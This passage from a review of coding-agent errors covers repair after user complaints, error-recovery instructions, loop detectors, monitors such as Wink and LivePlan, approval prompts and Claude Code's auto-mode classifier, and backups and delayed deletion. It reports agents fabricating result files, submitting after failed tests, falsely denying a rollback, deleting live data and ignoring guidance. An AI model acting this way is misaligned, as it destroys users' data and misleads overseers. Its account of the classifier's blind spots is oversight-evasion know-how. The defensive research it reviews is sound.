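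In a sample of 300 misses from related runs, at least 43 agents saw a test fail and submitted their work without seeing it pass, and the same test later failed in the hidden tests. These agents may have dismissed the result as unimportant, as agents did in *FeatureArc*. The true number could be higher because agents often print only a summary of their test results. Agents that saw no such result had no evidence of their error, so their misses fall outside the failure defined at the start.

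Repeated attempts would help if something could pick out the good ones. On average, models succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 71% of chains. But their reviews were 53% accurate, which suggests that they are poor at telling which attempts succeeded.

In that experiment, each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, with the authorship hidden. The models could write and run their own tests. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 92% of the correct implementations and rejected 23% of the wrong ones. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models.

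This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, whose models separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, but the errors here were probably harder to detect. Each wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it, usually after that agent had tested it, so the obvious errors were gone. The test is therefore hard, but realistic for a user who wants a second agent to check the first one's finished work.

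### "Verification failed"

Cuadron and Gupta then told the agents when their work had failed, information the agents had previously lacked. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, the agent received that request again in a new conversation, with a notice that outside verification had failed but no explanation of what was wrong. The agent had one round to repair the work before the next request arrived.

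On average, this raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6-sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been chance. The strict rate hardly moved, but it couldn't have risen much because later repairs don't count towards it.

Repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working feature broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent had to fix code without access to the conversation in which it had written it, so it may not have known what else depended on that code.

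A second version of the experiment comes closer to what happens when a user complains, because the message arrived in the same conversation, right after the faulty submission. The five models tested repaired between 29% and 45% of their misses in one round. In the other 55% to 71%, the error remained even though the agent had clear evidence that its work was wrong. This is the best available measurement of how often current agents fail to correct an error after a bare complaint, although Cuadron and Gupta didn't record whether the agents acknowledged the error in words, which the definition requires.

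Repeating the complaint helped less each time. After eight rounds, GPT-5.6 had repaired 54% of its misses and Kimi K3 59%. Naming the failing tests just once raised the repair rate for both from 30% to about 46%, which took about three rounds with the bare message. A test's name helps the agent see where to look, even though it doesn't explain the error. This supports the earlier explanation that agents often repeat a mistake because they have no reason in the complaint to change their diagnosis.

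Naming the tests helped even more when the repair took place in a new conversation. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate from 17% to 45%, while four rounds of the bare message reached only 29%. But 12% of the rounds with named tests broke something that had worked, compared with 7% of the first rounds with the bare message.

When three models continued from a damaged project in a new conversation, with no message about the error, they failed the next request as often as they did in the old conversation, or slightly more often. A new conversation may help an agent that someone has told about its error, but an agent that doesn't know about an error has no reason to look for it.

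When an agent did repair a miss, it failed the next request about as rarely as it did on verified code. When the miss remained, it failed between 23% and 31% of the time. Agents may have repaired the easier misses, so the repair may not account for all of this difference.

So far the agents had received the message only after a hidden test failed, but a real user will sometimes complain about correct work. To measure the effect of such false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta sent them at random to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In the same conversation, the agents almost always changed something, but they broke the work in fewer than 2% of cases. Chain completion fell by at most 2 points if one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, but most of the gain from the true alarms disappeared if half did.

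False alarms did more harm when the agent responded in a new conversation. When one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, the five models with complete results broke working code in 3.5% to 11.4% of those rounds. A user who only suspects an error therefore does better to raise it in the conversation where the agent did the work.

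## Detecting errors while the agent is running

A complaint can only help once a user has noticed the error. A monitor, meaning a program or second model that watches a run and flags or interrupts likely errors, can respond while the agent is still working. A harness with such checks built in would work roughly as follows:

1. It compares each new request with recent ones. If the agent keeps making the same request, the harness holds it back and warns the agent.
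2. If a command fails, it classifies the error by its wording.
3. It adds an instruction suited to that kind of error just before the model writes its next step.
4. It counts the attempts at recovery, so that the agent can't retry forever.
5. When the agent announces that it has finished, the harness runs the tests and returns any failures to the agent.
6. If the agent reaches the limit with the problem unsolved, the harness stops the run and tells the user what is still wrong.

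In the timeout example, the first four steps would do nothing, because no command failed and the agent made only two edits. The fifth would catch the error if the test compared the timeout in effect with the 60 seconds requested.

### Instructions instead of bare error messages

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, has most of these features. In his March 2026 account of it, Bui reports that a model given only the raw error message often apologised instead of trying to recover. He attributes this to the message not explaining how to recover.

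OpenDev sorts errors into six classes by matching patterns in their text: permission errors, missing files, edit mismatches, syntax errors, rate limits and timeouts. Each class has a template, which the harness fills in with details such as the file's path. An edit mismatch, for example, means that the file doesn't contain the text the agent wants to replace:

| Raw error message | With OpenDev's guidance |
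|---|---|
| "old_content not found" | The file has changed since the agent last read it, so the agent should "re-read the file and retry your edit with the current content" |

An earlier version of OpenDev answered every error with a generic "try again". Bui, its developer, observed that specific instructions worked substantially better, but he gives no figures and acknowledges that OpenDev still lacks a systematic quantitative evaluation.

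The model's standing instructions explain how to handle common errors. But Bui consistently saw models fail to follow such instructions in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls, so the harness repeats each one when it becomes relevant.

OpenDev also has a rule that applies to empty apologies. If the last command failed and the agent replies without requesting a tool, OpenDev adds the recovery instruction and runs the model again instead of ending the turn. It does this up to three times, then lets the agent move on or ask for help despite the failure. If the agent tries to finish with items left on its to-do list, OpenDev blocks it at most twice. These limits prevent endless loops, but an agent that keeps trying to stop can still do so without fixing the error.

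The rule also depends on the tool reporting a failure. The editing tool that Bram Cohen described returned "OK" when an edit had changed nothing, so a classifier would have had no error to find.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (November 2026) tested experimentally how the delivery of an error affects an agent's next step. The researchers gave 13 open models the same errors in different ways. They varied where the error appeared, whether an instruction came with it, and whether the failed request stayed in the context. Three kinds of error had a clear correct response:

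| Kind of error | Example | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The server is briefly unavailable | Repeat the request |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the value and try again |
| Unrecoverable | The agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |

The first experiment tested each of six models on 60 invented scenarios with every kind of error. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's result, five of the six repeated the request in at most 37% of cases. Qwen3-8B never did, and adding an instruction to the tool's result raised its retry rate only to 8%. When the harness instead removed the failed request and described the error in a note in the user's message, Qwen3-8B's retry rate rose to 100%, even without the instruction.

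For fixable errors, the instruction alone raised Qwen3-8B's rate of correct responses from 2% to 100%, so the right placement depends on the error as well as the model.

Removing the failed request made Llama models much less likely to stop after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of these errors when the conversation was unchanged, but after only 2% when the harness replaced the failed request with a note. When the harness kept the request and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped after 100% of them.

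Keeping the request and adding a new message worked best overall, though not for every model. In another test, with errors inserted at 30 points in real coding sessions, this method led to the correct next step in 56% of cases for one model and 58% for another, about 34 percentage points more than leaving the conversation unchanged.

These scores measure how well models follow an instruction that gives the right answer, not how well they diagnose errors. In practice, the harness has to classify the error first. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures, the harness's rules produced the right instruction for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong one for 3.9% and none for the rest. Still, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. A comparison system that knew the type of each planted fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, which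 suggests that better classification would help further. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the method made no measurable difference.

A wrong instruction can also do damage. If a payment request times out after the payment has gone through, an agent told to retry may charge the customer twice. A harness should therefore recommend a retry only for requests known to be safe to repeat.

### When the agent cannot get the data

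*Same Error, Different Recovery* also includes a small test with a real coding agent, Qwen Code, running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. In each of six small projects, the agent had to fetch data from a service, use it to write a result file, and run tests. The service refused every request and replied that access required a token. The agent had no token, so any result file it wrote would be fabricated.

In half of the runs, the harness added a note that retrying or changing the arguments would not help and that the agent should tell the user what had happened.

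| | Qwen3-8B, no note | Qwen3-8B, with note | Qwen3-32B, no note | Qwen3-32B, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the access problem | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrote a fabricated result file | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |

Each model attempted each task once with the note and once without, so the evidence of fabrication in this comparison comes from only five runs. Both models are much weaker than today's leading agents. The researchers counted reports by searching for keywords, then read the final messages and found that the search had overcounted reports in the runs without the note. Of the seven apparent reports in those runs, one claimed that the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two mentioned the error but left a fabricated file behind.

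The note didn't help as consistently when the service failed twice and then recovered. Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with the note and three without it, but Qwen3-8B passed two with it and three without.

### Repeated requests

OpenDev detects loops by turning each request, including its arguments, into a short fingerprint and keeping the last 20. If one fingerprint appears three times, the harness skips the request and warns the agent to try something else. If the agent repeats the request, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui added the pause, which the model can't bypass, because a model can ignore a warning. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates genetic analysis, a simpler reminder ended the loop in 12 of the 14 cases where it was triggered.

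Repeating a request isn't always a mistake. An agent that edits a program three times and runs the same test command after each edit would trigger OpenDev's rule as Bui describes it, although it may be working sensibly. *DeLoop* (2026) uses a stricter definition that includes the result. If *a*ₜ is the request at step *t* and *o*ₜ is the result, the step is a repeat when

(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some earlier step *i*.

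This rule ignores a rerun of the same tests if the output has changed. It would catch the agent in the timeout example if the agent printed the value again after its second edit, because the request and the answer, 30, would both be the same as before. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also exempts test reruns, commands whose output varies over time, and deliberate batch work.

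Agents that vary their mistakes are harder to catch. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, tested a rule that flagged recurring sequences of actions. The rule matched a manual review on 12 of 15 long runs, but it mistook legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, for a loop, and missed agents that rotated through several wrong approaches. *CURA* therefore recommends also checking for signs of progress, such as changes to files. That would help, but an agent that keeps changing the wrong file would still appear to be making progress.

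### Wink, an observer at Meta

Nanda and colleagues tested a monitor called Wink on real work at Meta, which they described in February 2026. They first measured how often the company's coding agents misbehaved without it. Their classifiers flagged about 29% of 42,920 sessions from five weeks of use:

| Misbehaviour | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Tool requests kept failing | 14.02% |
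| Made changes nobody asked for | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |

A session could have more than one problem. The team chose classifiers whose flags were right at least 80% of the time. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the share of sessions with ignored instructions fell from 18.69% to 13.19%, but the share with loops rose from 2.18% to 3.59%.

Wink uses a second model as an observer. It is asynchronous, meaning that the agent doesn't wait for it:

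1. At fixed intervals, such as every five steps, the harness sends the trajectory so far to the observer. The agent continues working.
2. The observer checks for the known types of misbehaviour and, if it finds one, writes guidance.
3. After each action, the harness checks whether guidance has arrived. If so, it adds the guidance to the agent's context, where the user can't see it.

In one session, the user asked for a particular code-review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began collecting the changes by hand. After the guidance named the tool and the setting, the agent ran the tool as requested.

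Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.93% of the 5,194 sessions with one intervention and 79.07% of the 5,360 sessions with several. The first figure probably overstates how well a single intervention works, because if the first one fails, the observer will often intervene again, and the session is then counted in the second group. Across both groups, the recovery rate was about 85%.

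"Recovered" also has a narrow definition. The judge, another model, checked only that the misbehaviour had stopped and progress had resumed over the next 15 steps, so an agent that stopped rereading a file and then started on a wrong repair could count as recovered. When the team checked tens of these judgements by hand, about 86% of the recoveries were genuine by this definition. Some agents had already recovered by the time the guidance arrived, so Wink did not cause every recovery.

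Two experiments compared agents with and without the guidance. In the first, the observer watched both groups but gave guidance to only one. It found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks on the group without guidance and 15.14% of its checks on the group with guidance, a reduction of about a fifth.

The second was an A/B test, in which the team switched Wink on for half of the live traffic for 15 days:

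| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Share of tool requests that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Tokens used per session | −5.3% |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% |
| Running time per session | −4.3%, not statistically significant |

These averages include the many sessions in which Wink didn't need to intervene, so the changes would be small even if its guidance usually worked. The results are good evidence that Wink saves some effort, but the test didn't measure whether the agents produced more correct code.

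The team also examined sessions in which the agent hadn't recovered. The agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of them and ended the task too early in 22%. Unlike OpenDev's pause, a monitor that only adds text can't prevent either failure.

### What each check can detect

A program can recognise a loop from the agent's behaviour without understanding the task. A wrong solution may involve no repetition or error message, so detecting it requires comparing it with what the user asked for.

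| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detector | The same request, or the same request and result | A new wrong approach each time |
| Error classifier | A command that fails with a familiar message | A command that succeeds but does the wrong thing |
| Observer model | Ignored instructions and unrequested changes | An error that looks like normal work |
| Rule that tests must run before submission | An agent that skips testing | Tests that check the wrong thing |
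| Tests based on the request | Behaviour that doesn't match the requirement | Any requirement that the tests leave out |

Even with the requirements, an observer can miss most failures, as the model that read partial runs for Zhao and colleagues did. Rules about testing also have limits, since the agents that Cuadron and Gupta studied usually tested their work and still missed errors.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a monitor, LivePlan, by whether the finished code passes a benchmark's tests, a stronger measure than Wink's recovery rate. LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect loops, long periods without progress and skipped stages of the work. If an agent tries to submit a change without testing it, LivePlan blocks the submission and explains what to do, up to five times in a row. A second model can write more specific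 advice, but only after a rule has detected a problem.

The table shows the share of real software issues resolved in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro.

| Model doing the work | No monitor | Rules with fixed advice | Advice from a model every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

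Monitoring can therefore lead to more correct results as well as tidier runs. But the advice came from stronger models than those doing the work, so some of the gain probably came from the stronger models helping to solve the problem. With fixed advice alone, the gain was only 2 to 6 points. LivePlan also helped the strongest of the three models least, and current agents are stronger still. The advice cost 1 to 6 cents per task.

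### False alarms and late warnings

An unnecessary warning can derail an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off with three rates. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without a monitor, *r* the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and *d* the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

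p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so the monitor helps only if p > d / (r + d).

A monitor that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one. In a pilot test with simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the monitor. The monitor turned about 12% of those failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. The success rate still rose by about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56), because the agent had so few successes to lose. If the same rates applied to an agent that failed only 20% of the time, its success rate would fall by about 42 points, though a better agent would probably have different rates.

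An accurate monitor can still make an agent less successful by interrupting it. The monitor in these experiments had a discrimination score of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen before. On a set of questions that required several pieces of evidence, it cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while one version left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once. A single interruption often made it abandon a correct answer and try something else.

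Vasudev and colleagues didn't test coding agents, and their interventions were crude. The monitor either undid the last action or warned the agent that it was likely to fail, usually without explaining why. More selective advice seems to do less damage. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the three models given advice every five steps on SWE-bench Pro failed 16, 11 and 17 issues that they had solved without advice. With LivePlan's more selective advice, they failed only 2, 2 and 7 such issues. Some of these failures are normal variation between runs.

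Waiting longer to warn the agent reduces the risk of interrupting good work, but the warning may come too late. Zhao and colleagues put the median window for recovery at one step, so an observer that checks every five steps will often miss it. An asynchronous observer takes even longer to deliver its guidance.

Liu and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek-V3 found the exact location of a bug at step 10, but an adviser that checked every five steps concluded that it hadn't and told it to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a repair after step 15, but the agent had already decided to end the run and left the bug unfixed.

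## Human approval, limited permissions and undo

An observer that runs alongside an agent may give its advice after the agent has acted. A human checkpoint avoids this because the agent must wait until a person approves, rejects or redirects it. Whether the checkpoint prevents an error depends on what the person can see and how closely they look.

### Approving, reviewing and interrupting

| Form | What the person sees | What it can catch | When it comes too late |
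|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A misread request or a task that has grown too large | Never, but it can't reveal errors that arise while the agent carries out the plan |
| Approving a command | Usually the command itself | An obviously dangerous command or a wrong target | After an earlier command has done the damage |
| Reviewing a finished change | The lines of code added and removed | Faulty code that nobody has released yet | After a command has deleted data, which the code may not show |
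| Interrupting a run | The agent's messages and actions as they appear | Work in the wrong direction | When the damage takes only seconds |

An agent doesn't wait for a person to interrupt it, so interrupting isn't strictly a human checkpoint. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that people also set limits before the agent starts.

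In the timeout example, if the agent had first shown a plan that read "change the timeout in `settings.py`", a user who knew about `settings_local.py` could have objected before the first edit. Catching an error early can also save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's actions partway through a task, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.5%.

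Some commands do damage so fast that a person can prevent it only by rejecting them before they run. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The clean-up script in the September case ran for 103 seconds and damaged about 470 files a second, so a developer who needed ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost roughly 4,700.

To do that, the person has to understand what the command will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show one line with the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The September developer might well have approved the clean-up script too, because it appeared to be for tidying a test copy.

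### How often people notice a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people pay attention to the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling the testers what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

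Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. But fatigue within the session can't be the main cause of the low rate, since the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. They may also have already been in the habit of approving prompts without reading them. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

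Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's rules. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which looked harmless but contained raw invoice rows. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

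| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew their job was to judge requests and unsafe ones were common. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a hundred will probably do worse. The better displays also took twice as long to read as the short description, which would be hard to keep up over hundreds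 of prompts a day.

In one study, people who set permission rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of an assistant's unrequested actions than people who decided on each action separately. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that tried to take seven actions nobody had requested. Those who decided on each action separately approved 40% of these actions, and 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It is unclear why people with rules approved more, and assignment to the groups wasn't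 fully random.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who didn't (43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for usage, which could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Although the habits are self-reported, the results give little reason to expect that publicising accidents will make users read prompts.

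*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against assuming that people who repeatedly approve an action want it automated, since they may be tired or under pressure to deliver. It suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. That would help people save their attention for the few prompts where a mistake would be permanent.

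### Letting a classifier approve

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that labels each action safe or dangerous. In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed.

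Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles a request:

1. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without the classifier, because they change nothing or version control can reverse them.
2. For other actions, a fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
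4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, so a confident false statement in them can't influence its decision. It doesn't receive the results of commands either, so it would miss a folder listing that revealed a Windows junction, even if the listing contradicted the agent's belief about where the copy ended.

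The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

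The gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss just because Anthropic was testing its own product. But it compares the classifier with people who mostly weren't paying attention. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and still advises users to review such changes to live systems themselves. Given how the testers performed, that advice can work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

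### Watching the run and reviewing the result

Many experienced users already let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the run. But it also notes, in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so some users may always have wanted to give the agent more independence and only later changed the setting.

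The study doesn't show how many errors these interruptions caught. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Interrupting works better for a misunderstanding than for a risky command, because the developer can usually discard the unwanted work.

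The record of an agent's actions can also mislead the person watching. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to order a pizza with a web agent. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. The researchers later built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it but were no more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

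Developers often review finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% and no visible human participation for 84%. People may still have read some of these changes, because a project's maintainers can read a change and accept it without comment.

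In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in about the same share of each, 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for humans. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% on people's work. Such an instruction may follow a careful reading, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the result. When reviewers do discuss AI code, they may give it more attention than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code by people.

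### Protection that does not depend on attention

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. This favours measures that limit what an agent can do or make its actions reversible:

- **Narrow credentials** give the agent only the access that the task needs.
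- **Separate test and live systems** keep experiments away from the data that customers use.
- **Sandboxes** restrict which files or network addresses a command can reach.
- **Restore points** let the user return files or data to an earlier saved state.
- **Delayed deletion** hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period.
- **Independent backups** are copies that the agent's credentials can't change or delete.

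Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on unaware in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and made false statements about what had happened in 11%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Serious losses are more likely to prompt a public report, so these percentages probably exaggerate the typical harm.

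The reports also show how protections fail. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` doesn't stop a Python program that deletes the same file. A sandbox can block legitimate work, which leads users to turn it off, and it doesn't protect the files inside it. Git history stored in the project folder isn't an independent backup, because the agent can delete it.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It saves a restore point after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task to the agent, but the user could still reject them. Agents succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without YoloFS. YoloFS covers only local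 files, so it wouldn't have protected the PocketOS database.

The next table shows what each measure would probably have changed in three of the deletions, judging from the published accounts.

| Measure | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Read-only access to live data would have blocked the command | A token limited to web domains would have blocked the deletion | Would have helped only if the agent's account couldn't delete the original files |
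| Separate test and live systems | Would have confined the damage to test data | The company had a staging environment, but the token also worked on live data | A copy without links to the original would have confined the damage |
| Sandbox | Would have helped if it blocked the live database | Could have hidden the token or blocked the connection to Railway | Would have blocked the deletions if it checked where the links led |
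| Restore point | Existed and worked, although the agent denied it | Existed, but disappeared with the volume | Could have restored the files if stored outside the script's reach |
| Delayed deletion | Uncertain, because the agent ran a general database command | Would have left time to cancel | Would have helped if it covered deletions by scripts |
| Independent backup | A second way to recover the data | Would have limited the loss to changes since the last backup, instead of three months | Would have saved the files and the Git history up to the last backup |

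An independent backup would have helped in all three cases, whatever the agent believed. It can't recover work done since the last copy or make a leaked password secret again, so it complements measures that block an action.

### What Replit and Railway changed

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. The Stack reports that he also said staging environments were in progress and that Replit was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Separate databases address the deletion and a planning mode addresses the breach of the code freeze, but neither would stop the agent from wrongly telling a user that a rollback is impossible.

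Railway already delayed deletions before the PocketOS incident, but only those made through its website. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that website users had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, while a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

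After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which summarises Railway's account, adds that Railway delayed the deletion of backups and was working on tokens with narrower permissions. Railway's connection for AI agents uses short-lived tokens and asks the user to consent to specific access.

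The delay has confused at least one customer. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw deleted volumes still in the list, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. The deletions had worked, and Railway had emailed a link for cancelling them. A coding agent could easily make the same mistake, so the API should also report that a deletion is pending.

### Where the remedy belongs

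People who have studied or suffered these losses disagree about who should prevent future ones. Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, an average of about 1.7 of these causes per report. These counts depend on how often the researchers blamed a harness for failing to stop a model's mistake, so they don't settle the dispute.

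In 130 of the reports, the model's action didn't match what the user wanted. Permission systems can't correct that misunderstanding, and a backup doesn't help a user whose agent keeps apologising and resubmitting the same broken code. The drop in ignored instructions between two Claude models at Meta suggests that better models do help, but Crane points out that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules. In 28 of the reports, the instruction had dropped out of the context, and Zhong and colleagues note that a better model alone can't solve that.

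The case for better default settings rests on how people behave. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A safe default protects people who would never configure one, but they turn it off if it blocks too much. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

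Crane argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the services that carry out its requests. He wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens to have narrow permissions, and backups to be stored elsewhere. The delay that Railway introduced is good evidence for this view, because it works for any model and any careless user. Its drawback, as Abdelwahab notes, is that automated deployment scripts had relied on the API acting immediately. The September agent was also working with files on its user's own disk, where there was no outside provider to enforce a delay.

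Some critics blame the users' own practices. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said users should be fine if they don't leave a live access key in a stray file. The Stack similarly suggests that Lemkin should have read Replit's documentation, and Reddit users criticised the September developer for having no remote backup. The last criticism is the strongest, because the developer could have kept a remote copy, which would have saved most of the work. The forum reply is weaker as a criticism of Crane, because he says Railway never warned him how much the access key could do.

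The case for infrastructure safeguards is strongest for permanent losses, because an access token with narrow permissions or a delayed deletion doesn't rely on anyone noticing the error. In an everyday failure, such as editing the wrong settings file, the agent has permission to make the change and destroys nothing, so the model, its harness and the user's tests have to catch the mistake.

### An example: a database migration

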